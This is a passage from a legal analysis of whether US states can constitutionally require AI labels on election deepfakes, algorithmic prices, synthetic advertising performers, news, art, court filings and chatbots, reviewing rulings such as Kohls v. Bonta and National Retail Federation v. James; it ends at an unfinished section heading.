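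In 2025 he added that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". This objection is much broader, because it applies even to a label in small type. It is also harder to accept in this case, because Kohls had titled his own video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" and the joke evidently still worked. Kohls may reasonably object to putting the state's wording in the video itself. But Musk's repost did not mention that the video was a parody, which is a good argument for a label that stays with the video when people share it.

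California asked Mendez to remove the type-size rule and keep the rest of the label requirement. He refused, because what remained would have required labels on satire but not on serious fakes meant to deceive. In 2024 he had left in force a rule for audio recordings, which he then thought reasonable on its face. It required a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. A year later he struck it down as well, because it applied only to candidates' recordings of themselves.

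Mendez did not rule out labels altogether. In the 2024 order, Mendez wrote that label requirements "could pass constitutional muster" if narrow enough. In the 2025 judgment, Mendez criticized the remaining provisions for singling out certain speakers instead of "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled".

The final order protects fewer people than the preliminary one did. The 2024 injunction stopped the state from enforcing almost all of AB 2839, but the 2025 injunction stops it only from enforcing the law against the three named plaintiffs. Neither order names the private recipients whom the law allows to sue, so if a viewer sued another parodist, the parodist would have to persuade a state judge to agree with Mendez.

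### Hawaii: a disclaimer that anyone could use

Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election. A first violation was a petty misdemeanor, and a violation intended to cause violence was a felony. Unlike California, Hawaii let anyone avoid the ban with a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to state that the media had been manipulated and showed something that did not occur. In a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text. Anyone who edited existing media also had to cite each original source.

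The plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, whose planned posts included an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green. The state argued that the act could not cover The Bee, because no reasonable viewer would believe content that called itself satire. Judge Shanlyn Park rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that people had mistaken The Bee's articles for news, that fact-checkers had reviewed them, and that the act had no exemption for satire.

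Unlike California's law, Act 191 covered media that risked changing how people vote in either direction, so Park found that it did not appear to discriminate by viewpoint on its face. But she predicted that it would do so in practice, because candidates rarely sue over fakes that help them. The state conceded that the act was content-based and that it treated broadcasters and online services differently from other speakers, and Park applied strict scrutiny.

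Park found Hawaii's interest compelling, though the state's record was thinner than California's. Nothing showed that Hawaii's legislature had considered examples of deepfakes affecting an election, and no study in the record confirmed its claim that they lead to election violence. The state's expert agreed that voter education could help people recognize political deepfakes, and objected only that it would need "a larger investment of resources" than a ban. Citing *NIFLA*, Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii already prohibited knowingly lying about the time and place of voting, and it offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate.

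Park's finding that targeted counter speech appeared to be a viable alternative is easier to criticize. The experts disagreed about whether corrections can catch up with a deepfake, and a judge deciding a case without a trial is not supposed to choose between conflicting evidence. But Hawaii could not easily object, because it had also argued that no material facts were in dispute and asked for judgment without a trial.

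Park discussed the disclaimer in only one paragraph. She treated it as another content-based rule, relied on the Ninth Circuit's statement in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that compelled noncommercial disclosures face strict scrutiny, and quoted Mendez's line about killing the joke. She agreed with the plaintiffs that the disclaimer would change their message. She did not consider there whether a smaller disclaimer would have been acceptable.

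The ruling came three days before the act's restrictions were due to resume for the 2026 election. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary over an "overly broad government response".

### Montana: satire was exempt, but the law still failed

The preamble to Montana's SB 25, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*, compares a deepfake to forcing someone to say or do something on video. The law applies during the 60 days before voting begins. It exempts satire without requiring a disclaimer, so it doesn't have the fault Mendez found in California's label requirement for satire.

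The case began with flyers that the committee Accountability in State Government mailed before the 2026 primary. The committee added the pride flags and pronoun buttons to criticize legislators' votes on gender-related bills. Another mailer criticized a vote to raise the gas tax by showing money flowing from a gasoline pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the committee. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued on May 6, while the candidates' complaints were pending. Their lawyer, Matthew Monforton, called Montana legislators "the biggest crybabies in the nation", according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

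KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that both sides argued the motion for an injunction on August 21, a day after the Commissioner of Political Practices conceded that the mailers were satire. Judge Susan Watters held that the commissioner's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case. The committee planned more advertisements for the general election, and according to Lutey, Watters found its fear of enforcement legitimate because of what happened during the primary.

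On September 16 Watters granted a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's summary of the order, SB 25 restricts speech based on content and viewpoint, and it is not narrowly tailored to serve the state's compelling interest in protecting elections.

The finding that Montana's law discriminates by viewpoint is plausible but not obvious. As quoted by MediaPost, the law covers depictions made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". The first part singles out attacks, but Montana could answer that the second also covers flattering fakes, such as an invented picture of a candidate receiving a medal. Deleting the words about reputation would make the law much easier to defend as viewpoint-neutral, though it would still be content-based.

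Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* and limited the injunction to the plaintiffs. Any other committee that used a deepfake in Montana before the November election still had to add the disclaimer or show that its advertisement was satire. AI Challenge Watch's timeline lists no appeal.

### Did the ban fail, or the label?

The three laws used labels differently, and the judges gave the labels different amounts of attention.

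| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could avoid the ban with a label | Satirists, candidates depicting themselves, broadcasters | Anyone | Anyone |
| Realistic satire | Needed a label | Needed a label | Exempt |
| Why the ban failed | Content, viewpoint and speaker discrimination; less restrictive means available | Content and speaker discrimination; less restrictive means available | Content and viewpoint discrimination; not narrowly tailored |
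| Ruling on the label itself | Compelled speech, and too large even under more lenient tests | Compelled, content-based speech; size not examined | None reported |

Courts have examined a label in detail only in the California opinions, where the defect they explained most fully was the label's size. The Hawaii opinion supports the broader claim that any required disclaimer on noncommercial political speech faces strict scrutiny. The Montana plaintiffs also objected to the state's prescribed disclaimer, but the reported grounds for the injunction concern the law's restrictions on speech.

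A ban on unlabeled deepfakes and a duty to label deepfakes prohibit the same act, publishing a deepfake without a label, so separating them may seem artificial. A state could therefore argue that its ban is only a labeling requirement, while challengers can argue just as logically that a labeling requirement is a ban for anyone who refuses to use the state's words.

The difference between a ban and a label still matters because it changes what the state has to justify. Judges rejected the bans partly because more speech could correct a lie. A label is more speech, and Judge Mendez listed labeling among the less restrictive ways to regulate fakes. Legislatures also tend to limit bans to harmful content, since few people would accept a ban on harmless fakes. Those harm clauses caused California's viewpoint problem and much of the vagueness in the California and Hawaii laws. A short label is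 a small enough burden that a legislature can require it on both flattering and damaging fakes, without asking anyone to predict how a fake will affect an election.

### Two cases that did not settle the question

California passed a companion law, AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. Mendez struck it down in August 2025. Particle News' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban* reports that he relied only on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the First Amendment arguments. Section 230 is therefore a separate obstacle for states that want platforms to label users' videos. It does not protect the person who made the video, so a campaign that refuses to label its own videos cannot use it as a defense.

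Minnesota's 2023 law bans election deepfakes even if they are labeled. State Representative Mary Franson and Kohls challenged it, but Franson did not ask for a preliminary injunction until 16 months after the law passed. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit held that this delay justified denying the injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Minnesota may keep enforcing the law while the case continues, but the court's reasoning about delay does not help other states defend their own laws.

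### The states' best argument: "paid for by"

Campaign advertisements have carried compelled speech for decades. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) is best known for letting corporations spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a disclaimer rule. A conservative group wanted to run short television advertisements for its film attacking Hillary Clinton. Federal law required four seconds of on-screen text naming who was responsible for each one, even if it lasted only ten seconds.

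The Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny. It reasoned that a disclaimer may burden speakers but doesn't stop them from speaking, and that voters benefit from knowing who is behind a message. It added that the disclaimers prevent confusion by making clear that no candidate or party paid for the advertisement. The Court later made the test somewhat stricter in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a case about charities' donor lists. It required disclosure laws under exacting scrutiny to be narrowly tailored, though not to use the least restrictive means.

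Appeals courts have since upheld much longer disclaimers. In *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), the First Circuit approved a Rhode Island law that makes certain groups name their five largest donors on their election advertisements. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit declined to block a San Francisco rule that makes committees name their top three donors in their advertisements. If one of those donors is itself a committee, the advertisement must also name that committee's top two donors.

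A state can argue that if a city may make a committee list its donors' donors on a mailer, the state may require a few words about AI. The label takes less space, and because it names nobody, it can't expose a donor to harassment. It may also help voters more directly, because a label on a realistic fake warns them that the event may never have happened, while a donor's name only lets them guess at motives. All three judges in the deepfake cases found the interest in protecting elections compelling, which is more than exacting scrutiny requires.

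California made a version of this argument for its satire label. Mendez answered in 2025 that satirists work in a creative setting unlike campaign finance, and that disclosure laws compelling noncommercial speech face strict scrutiny anyway. The first point is sound for a person who posts jokes on YouTube but much weaker for a registered committee that pays to mail flyers to voters, which is what campaign finance law ordinarily covers. The second goes too far if it includes campaign disclaimers, because *No on E*, which binds trial judges in California, applied exacting scrutiny to them.

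Still, a "paid for by" disclaimer gives a fact about the speaker, while an AI label describes the message and may suggest that the audience should not believe it. Montana's label does this openly, because it states that the picture falsely appears to be authentic. A committee that altered a photograph to make a point about a real vote could fairly object that the state is disputing its message. The phrase "made with AI" casts much less doubt on the message.

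### How far do *McIntyre* and *McManus* help challengers?

Challengers can cite two decisions in which courts rejected election disclosure rules. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required election literature to name its author. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It held that authors may choose whether to include their names, just as they choose the rest of a document's content, and that the state's interest in giving voters more information did not justify requiring a name.

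That reasoning applies directly to AI labels, because someone who makes a digital leaflet can argue that if McIntyre could omit her own name, they can omit the software's. States can reply that anonymity deserves special protection because people who sign unpopular opinions may lose their jobs or friends, while mentioning an image generator carries no such risk. They can add that Ohio's law covered leaflets containing nothing false, while a label requirement limited to realistic fakes addresses deception. These are fair distinctions, but *McIntyre* remains a serious obstacle to any law that covers individuals who spend little or nothing. The Court distinguished McIntyre's leaflets from the financial disclosures that candidates and their supporters must make.

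In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing a political advertising law against the newspapers that had sued. The law, passed after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, required online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to publish details about who had bought their political advertisements and keep records for the state to inspect. The court did not choose between strict and exacting scrutiny because the law failed even exacting scrutiny. Russian operatives had relied mostly on unpaid posts and on large social networks, so paid advertisements on newspaper sites were a poor target. The law also gave publishers a reason to refuse all political advertisements, as Google had already done in Maryland.

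A disclosure law can fail exacting scrutiny, as Maryland's did in *McManus*. But the Fourth Circuit stressed that Maryland had burdened publishers instead of the people who bought the advertisements. The decision would therefore help a newspaper that had to label a campaign's advertisement much more than it would help the campaign.

### Would a label for committees' own advertisements survive?

California's AB 2355 comes closest to a "paid for by" rule for AI. It requires political committees to label advertisements that they generated or substantially altered with AI. None of the three rulings concerned this law, and it lacks most of the defects that the judges identified. It bans nothing, applies whether an advertisement praises or attacks a candidate, and does not cover individual parodists. The state's campaign regulator enforces it, so a rival's supporters can't sue under it, as they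 could under AB 2839. The committees it covers already put disclaimers on their advertisements.

AB 2355 appears to require labels even on advertisements that could not deceive anyone, such as a committee's AI-generated cartoon of the governor as an ostrich. It also does not cover fakes made by hand, which weakens any claim that it targets deception. Under exacting scrutiny, a court might accept that gap, since a legislature does not have to solve a whole problem at once, but it would be less likely to accept a requirement for labels that serve no purpose.

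Political committees can also produce satire. Accountability in State Government, in the Montana case, was a political committee, and a similar law in Montana would have required labels on its pride flags and gasoline pump. Mendez's objection about jokes would then conflict directly with the campaign finance precedents. A small notice at the foot of a mailer, next to the line about who paid for it, seems unlikely to ruin a joke about a gas tax. A judge who disagrees could exempt that committee's satire in an as-applied challenge and leave the label in place for other advertisements.

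AB 2355 would probably survive a facial challenge under exacting scrutiny, particularly if the regulator reads "substantially altered" to exclude changes that mislead nobody. It would probably fail under strict scrutiny, because the state could instead run its own warnings or maintain a public database of AI-made advertisements. In the Ninth Circuit, *X Corp.* supports strict scrutiny for compelled noncommercial speech generally, while *No on E* applies exacting scrutiny to campaign disclaimers. *No on E* should control a rule about committees' paid advertisements because it is more specific, but an appeals panel could decide that it covers only facts about who paid.

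All three rulings come from courts in the Ninth Circuit, so they are also weak evidence of how judges elsewhere would decide. A judge in Rhode Island would start from *Gaspee*, would not be bound by *X Corp.*, and would have good reason to treat a short AI label on a committee's mailer as one more line in a disclaimer the law already requires.

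## Can a state require labels on AI-made advertising, news and art?

Outside politics, whether a state can defend an AI label depends mostly on how closely the labeled speech is tied to a sale. Courts will probably uphold a required label beside a price or in an advertisement, but probably not one on a news story or a novel. New York illustrates this range because its legislature passed disclosure mandates for prices, advertisements and news between May 2025 and June 2026.

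### Prices set by an algorithm

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies to businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm. When such a business shows the price to a consumer in New York, it must display this notice on or near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

The act defines an algorithm as an automated process that follows a set of rules, so a simple program that gives returning customers a discount can need the notice, just as a machine-learning system can. Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The act exempts insurers, many financial companies and discounts for existing subscribers. The attorney general must first send a letter giving the business time to comply. If the business doesn't, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

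The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, days before the act took effect. Its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) argues that the notice misleads customers in two ways. Customers may think a store has used sensitive facts, such as their income or health, when it knows only that they left a pair of shoes in an online cart. They may also assume that the store has raised the price, although retailers often use these programs to offer discounts. The federation also objects to the notice's passive voice because it suggests that machines rather than people set prices.

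On October 8, 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the case, *National Retail Federation v. James*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion. Rakoff applied *Zauderer* review, the lenient test for factual commercial disclosures. He found the notice factual because the act requires it only when a business has set a price this way. The retailers cited the Ninth Circuit's ruling on glyphosate warnings to argue that true words can mislead. Rakoff replied that the problem in that case was one word, "known", which had a technical meaning that shoppers would miss, and that the retailers had only speculated about how shoppers would react to the whole notice.

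He also found the notice uncontroversial because nobody disputes that a particular store uses algorithmic pricing, even if people argue about whether the practice is fair. The store can add that it thinks the practice benefits customers. The burden was light because a store can print the single sentence in any font that customers can easily see.

The retailers also argued that *Zauderer* review covers only laws that correct misleading advertising. Rakoff followed the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him, in applying it to laws that give customers material information. But in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), that court blocked a Vermont law requiring labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had relied on shoppers' wish to know, and the court held that "consumer curiosity" was not enough when the hormone made no discernible difference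 to the milk. Rakoff distinguished the pricing notice because a price is one of the terms of the sale. Many AI labels are more like the milk label, since they describe how something was made rather than what the buyer gets.

The retailers have appealed to the Second Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the appeal as pending. The chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation both support the retailers. The foundation's summary, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), calls the notice "large and ominous", although the act sets no minimum size. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports New York and warns that companies can use personal data to find the highest price each customer would pay.

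Rakoff's finding that the notice isn't misleading is the easiest part of the ruling to attack. On appeal, the National Retail Federation cites a dictionary that associates "personal data" especially with confidential information, such as finances or medical history. The act's definition is much wider. If shoppers understand the phrase in the narrower sense, it has the same defect as "known" in the glyphosate warning. The federation wants to test this with consumer surveys, but Rakoff dismissed the case before either side could gather evidence. The federation cites a 2022 Second Circuit decision under which judges should rarely dismiss First Amendment claims so early.

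The Second Circuit could therefore send the case back without deciding whether the notice is constitutional. The federation has not appealed Rakoff's refusal to block the act, so New York could keep enforcing it in the meantime.

### Invented people in advertisements

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's synthetic performer law on December 11, 2025. If a business creates an advertisement for its own goods or services and actually knows that a computer-generated person appears in it, the business must disclose this conspicuously in the advertisement but may choose the words. Hoodline (2026) reports penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

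Most of Rakoff's reasoning applies easily to this law. A shampoo advertisement is commercial speech, and the disclosure is true whenever the law requires it. Nobody disputes whether a particular model exists. Advertisers also have a weaker objection than the retailers did, because the state doesn't dictate their words.

The state's difficulty is explaining why customers need to know that a performer is AI-generated. The label describes the advertisement, not the shampoo, so an advertiser could cite *Amestoy* and argue that using an invented model doesn't change the product. The state has a good answer when the advertisement uses the performer as evidence about the product. A generated customer who says the shampoo cured her dandruff never used it, and a generated model in a dress doesn't show how the fabric hangs on a real body.

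The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). A television commercial appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper until a razor could shave it clean, but the advertiser had used loose sand on plexiglass. The Court held that the hidden substitution was deceptive because viewers thought they were watching proof. It contrasted this with a scene that uses mashed potato because ice cream melts under studio lights, but isn't offered as proof of anything.

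A generated customer who praises a shampoo is offered as evidence of the product's quality, like the sandpaper, while a generated passer-by in a bank's commercial is only part of the scene, like the mashed potato. New York's law covers both if the figure counts as a performer. A general challenge would probably still fail because advertisers often use people to show that a product works or fits. A bank that wanted only anonymous background figures would have a better chance with an as-applied challenge.

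The purpose New York gives for the law could also matter. *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI* (Hughes, 2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA, the union for performers and broadcasters, was one of the law's biggest supporters. Protecting performers' jobs is a legitimate goal, but a label serves it only by making synthetic performers less attractive to customers or advertisers. That would support the complaint that the state is making companies disparage their own advertisements. New York would do better to rely instead on customers' interest in knowing whether a real person stands behind a claim.

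The law is easier to defend because it exempts promotions for films, games and other expressive works when the work uses the same performer. Such promotions often reproduce part of a work that has full First Amendment protection. A shampoo company might object that the exemption favors studios. Rakoff rejected a similar complaint about the pricing act's exceptions, reasoning that a disclosure rule doesn't stop the businesses it covers from communicating.

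### News stories

New York's FAIR News Act, which would require labels on news substantially created by generative AI, is much harder to defend. It passed 53–7 in the Senate and 130–1 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). It was still awaiting the governor's decision on November 4, when the public interest group NYPIRG urged her to approve it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). She has until December 31 to sign or veto it, and if she signs, it takes effect 60 days later.

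Hochul could also bargain over the wording. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that in November Hochul approved at least five other bills after lawmakers agreed to amend them the following year. An obvious request would be a definition of "substantially."

The New York State Senate's text requires the label to state that generative AI "substantially created" the content. The label must appear at the top of a page, image or video, or be spoken at the start of a recording. The bill covers anything accessible in New York, so an Ohio newspaper with a website would have to comply. Its definition of news media includes "entertainment reports or programming", which could cover a comedy podcast.

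The main obstacle is *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Florida's right-of-reply law for political candidates. The Court reasoned that printing replies takes money and space, so cautious editors might avoid controversy. It also held that even if a reply cost nothing, the law would intrude on editors' choice of what to print.

The first reason in *Tornillo* applies only weakly, because a one-line label costs far less to print than a reply and doesn't make a newspaper publish its opponent's views. The second applies directly, because an editor who must open a story with the state's wording no longer controls how it begins. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, relies on *Tornillo* and expects courts to apply strict scrutiny.

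New York can cite *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required newspapers to publish their owners' names and mark paid articles as advertisements. But those duties were conditions for using a reduced postal rate, and they concerned ownership and payment, not how reporters wrote their stories. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press similarly told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that media companies have long had to disclose business details, but this bill concerns editorial content.

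Rottman also argues that singling out one technology forces newsrooms to take a position in a public controversy. The label alone is weak evidence of that, since it only states how the article was made. The bill's findings strengthen his argument. According to them, AI-generated content contains false or misleading material and plagiarizes its sources, and the state has a strong interest in "the preservation of human news work". A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislature wants readers to think less of the labeled stories.

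The sponsors reply that readers can't trust the news unless they know who or what produced it. In the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, Senator Patricia Fahy says trust in the media is at an all-time low, and Assemblymember Nily Rozic stresses transparency. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA union, adds in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's report that newsrooms can change their own AI rules whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. This is a fair criticism of voluntary standards, since readers have no practical way to check whether a reporter or a program wrote a story.

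Even if trust in news is a compelling interest, the bill is poorly tailored to serve it. Calvert cites a Pew Research Center finding that 57 percent of Americans have low confidence in journalists to act in the public's best interests, and suspects that much of this distrust predates generative AI. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* objects that liability depends on the tool used rather than the accuracy of the story. The bill would require a label on an accurate AI-written report of a school board meeting but not on a false story by a human reporter.

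The exemption for content that is eligible for copyright weakens the fit between the bill and its purpose. According to the New York State Broadcasters Association, nearly everything that stations broadcast is eligible, so the bill might have little practical effect. New York could use this to show that the burden is light. But under strict scrutiny the state would also have to show that the bill serves its purpose, and a label that almost never appears can do little to increase trust.

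A newsroom could also face an investigation over a story that needed no label. The bill lets the attorney general issue subpoenas, and deciding whether a story is exempt requires finding out how much a person contributed to it. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects in Calvert's article that the state could investigate how reporters gather and write the news. Such an investigation could be a heavier burden than the label, particularly if the newsroom has recently criticized the attorney general.

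Rottman also worries that a judge could use the bill's injunction power to halt publication. The bill allows a court to order a publisher to stop an ongoing violation, which the publisher could normally do by adding the label. A publisher that refused on principle to add it would have to take the story down.

Under strict scrutiny, New York would also have to explain why milder measures would not work. It already gives local news outlets payroll tax credits worth $30 million a year, which support human journalists without compelling anyone to speak. It could fund a voluntary mark for stories written by people. It could probably also act against a publisher that sells subscriptions by falsely promising that people write every article, because that promise is advertising. Because the state has these options and the bill still does not define "substantially", the bill would probably not survive.

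A law requiring news sites to publish whatever general policy they have on AI would be a closer case. According to Rakoff's opinion, the Second Circuit concluded in *Volokh v. James* (2025) that *Zauderer* review would allow New York to make social networks disclose their content moderation policies. A newspaper could still invoke *Tornillo*, but the state would not be attaching a statement to each story or investigating how reporters wrote it.

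### Books, music and visual art

A state has an even weaker case for requiring a label on a novel, a song or a painting. Selling a novel doesn't make it commercial speech, and fiction doesn't claim to be an accurate record, so the state can't easily argue that readers are being deceived. A celebrity can publish a memoir without naming the ghostwriter. An author who leaves out the software's role can also cite *McIntyre*, the case about unsigned leaflets.

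Appeals courts have rejected other labels on creative works. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois rule requiring a four-square-inch "18" sticker on video games the state considered sexually explicit. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit kept Texas from enforcing a law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools. Both labels required a judgment about a work's content, so these cases don't settle whether a state can require a "Made with AI" label, which only states how a work was made.

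A state would still need a compelling reason to require the label, and the reasons it is likely to give are weak. Readers may be curious, but in *Amestoy* curiosity was not enough to justify a label on milk, where a state needs a less compelling reason. A state may want to help human artists earn a living, but it can do that with grants and prizes instead.

A state has a stronger case for requiring disclosure in the sale of a work than in the work itself. Collectors often pay more for a picture because a particular person painted it, so the method of production is part of what they are buying. That distinguishes art from the milk in *Amestoy*. California and New York have long required dealers in limited-edition prints to give buyers written details about the edition and how it was produced. A state could plausibly add a line about AI to that paperwork, since the dealer is describing goods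 to a customer.

The same approach might work for the page where an online shop sells a book or an album. The author could object that the page also presents the work to readers, and that no court would let a state require the same words on the cover. A judge would have to decide whether the page is mainly a sales notice, and a requirement to add a short factual entry beside the price and page count would have a fair chance of being upheld. This approach can't apply to a musician who posts a song for free, because nobody is buying anything.

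A New York bill would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that their output "may be inaccurate". Two lawmakers introduced it after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues. Governor Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026, partly because it would have covered artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

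Her objection follows the distinction that courts draw, though her veto is not a legal precedent, and technology companies, Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had all lobbied on the bill. Clyde Vanel, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes for a compromise next year. A version limited to systems that people use to find information would address much of her objection.

### Court filings

Courts also require AI disclosures, with little constitutional difficulty. Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado has a standing order requiring every filing to include a signed certificate stating whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. If someone did, each person who helped draft the filing must certify that a human checked the AI-generated text for accuracy and that the legal citations are real.

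A plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* objected that the order compelled speech. Wang rejected this argument and several others in April 2026 as "without merit". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* agrees with the result and explains that courts routinely require filings to include information such as word counts, tables of contents and statements about who paid for a brief. Courts also forbid things that people may say elsewhere, such as personal insults against a judge.

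Courts have this power because parties use filings to ask a judge to act, and the judge needs to be able to rely on them. An invented precedent can waste the other side's money or lead to a wrong decision. The certificate also doesn't interfere with what the parties tell the public. A litigant who dislikes the rule can publish an article against it without a certificate. The blog post leaves open whether a judge could make lawyers express an opinion, for example by including the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief.

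Wang's order also avoids two problems with the FAIR News Act. Every filer must sign a certificate, including those who used no AI, so the requirement doesn't single anyone out. The order covers AI used in any part of the drafting, so nobody has to decide how much AI use is "substantial".

Opponents of compelled disclosure follow disclosure rules themselves. For example, the National Retail Federation's brief against New York's pricing notice begins with a required statement about the federation's corporate ownership and ends with a certificate that it contains 11,529 words.

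## Can a state make a chatbot say that it is not human?

Chatbot laws require companies to give the state's message during a conversation instead of on a finished picture or article. A state can probably make a company tell users once that they are talking to software. Repeated reminders are harder to defend, and a general warning that chatbots may not suit children is the hardest. No court appears to have ruled on any of these requirements, so these predictions rely on cases about other products.

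### From hidden bots to companions

California passed an early bot law, SB 1001, in 2018. It applies to anyone who uses a bot online intending to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity. Whoever uses the bot must also intend to deceive that person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

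The original bill would have required bots to be labeled regardless of what they posted, and large platforms to act on reports of unlabeled bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people also use bots for poetry and satire, and that someone accused of being a bot might have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise. Legislators removed the platform duties and limited the bill to deception about sales and votes. The narrower bill is easy to defend but covers little. For example, it arguably doesn't cover a campaign bot that poses as a voter and posts only true statements.

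Utah's 2024 law originally required some regulated businesses to disclose their use of AI at the start of an interaction and others to disclose it only when asked, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. Amendments in 2025 narrowed both duties. The customer's request must now be clear and unambiguous, and people in licensed occupations must disclose AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those involving personalized medical or legal advice.

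Utah was also one of five states that passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum explains that Maine's law requires a business to give clear and conspicuous notice if its use of AI could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are talking to a real person. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice whether or not anyone is likely to be confused. It took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

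California narrowed its companion chatbot law, SB 243, as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that required a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and every three hours afterward. A later California Legislature analysis describes a version with the same schedule, but only where a reasonable person would be misled. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), kept that condition and dropped the schedule for adults. Operators must send reminders every three hours only to users they know are minors.

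Other states followed in 2026. Gluck and Fryc now count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that by September twelve states had companion chatbot laws, all of which require a notice that the user is communicating with AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect during 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the text of the Oregon and Washington laws beside California's.

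| Law | What triggers the notice | What it must convey | How often | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | Intent to deceive someone about a sale or a vote | That the account is a bot | Not specified | State unfair competition law |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | A clear request, or a high-risk interaction with a licensed occupation | That the person is dealing with AI | On request, or at the start if high-risk | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
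| Maine (2025) | A reasonable consumer could be misled | That the consumer is not dealing with a human | Not specified | State unfair trade practices law |
| New York companion law (2025) | Any AI companion interaction | That the user is not communicating with a human | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day |
| California SB 243, all users | A reasonable person would be misled | That the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | Not specified | Private suits; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
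| California SB 243, known minors | Operator knows the user is a minor | The same, plus a reminder to take a break | Every three hours | As above |
| Oregon SB 1546 | A reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human | That the output is artificial and not from a natural person | Not specified for adults; every three hours for likely minors, with a break reminder | Private suits |
| Washington HB 2225 | Any companion chatbot interaction | That the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | At the start, then every three hours; every hour for minors | Private suits and state consumer protection law |

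In Washington, a court can triple an injured person's damages, up to $25,000, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. WashU Law lists July 1, 2027 as the start date for the Idaho and Nebraska laws, six months after Oregon's and Washington's.

The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do, and Gluck warns that their laws may therefore cover tutors and general assistants. Oregon requires evidence of a relationship, including memory of earlier sessions and unprompted questions about emotional topics. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate "human conversation and interaction". That describes nearly every chatbot, but Tobey and colleagues note that these laws exempt business tools.

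### Is a chatbot's output speech?

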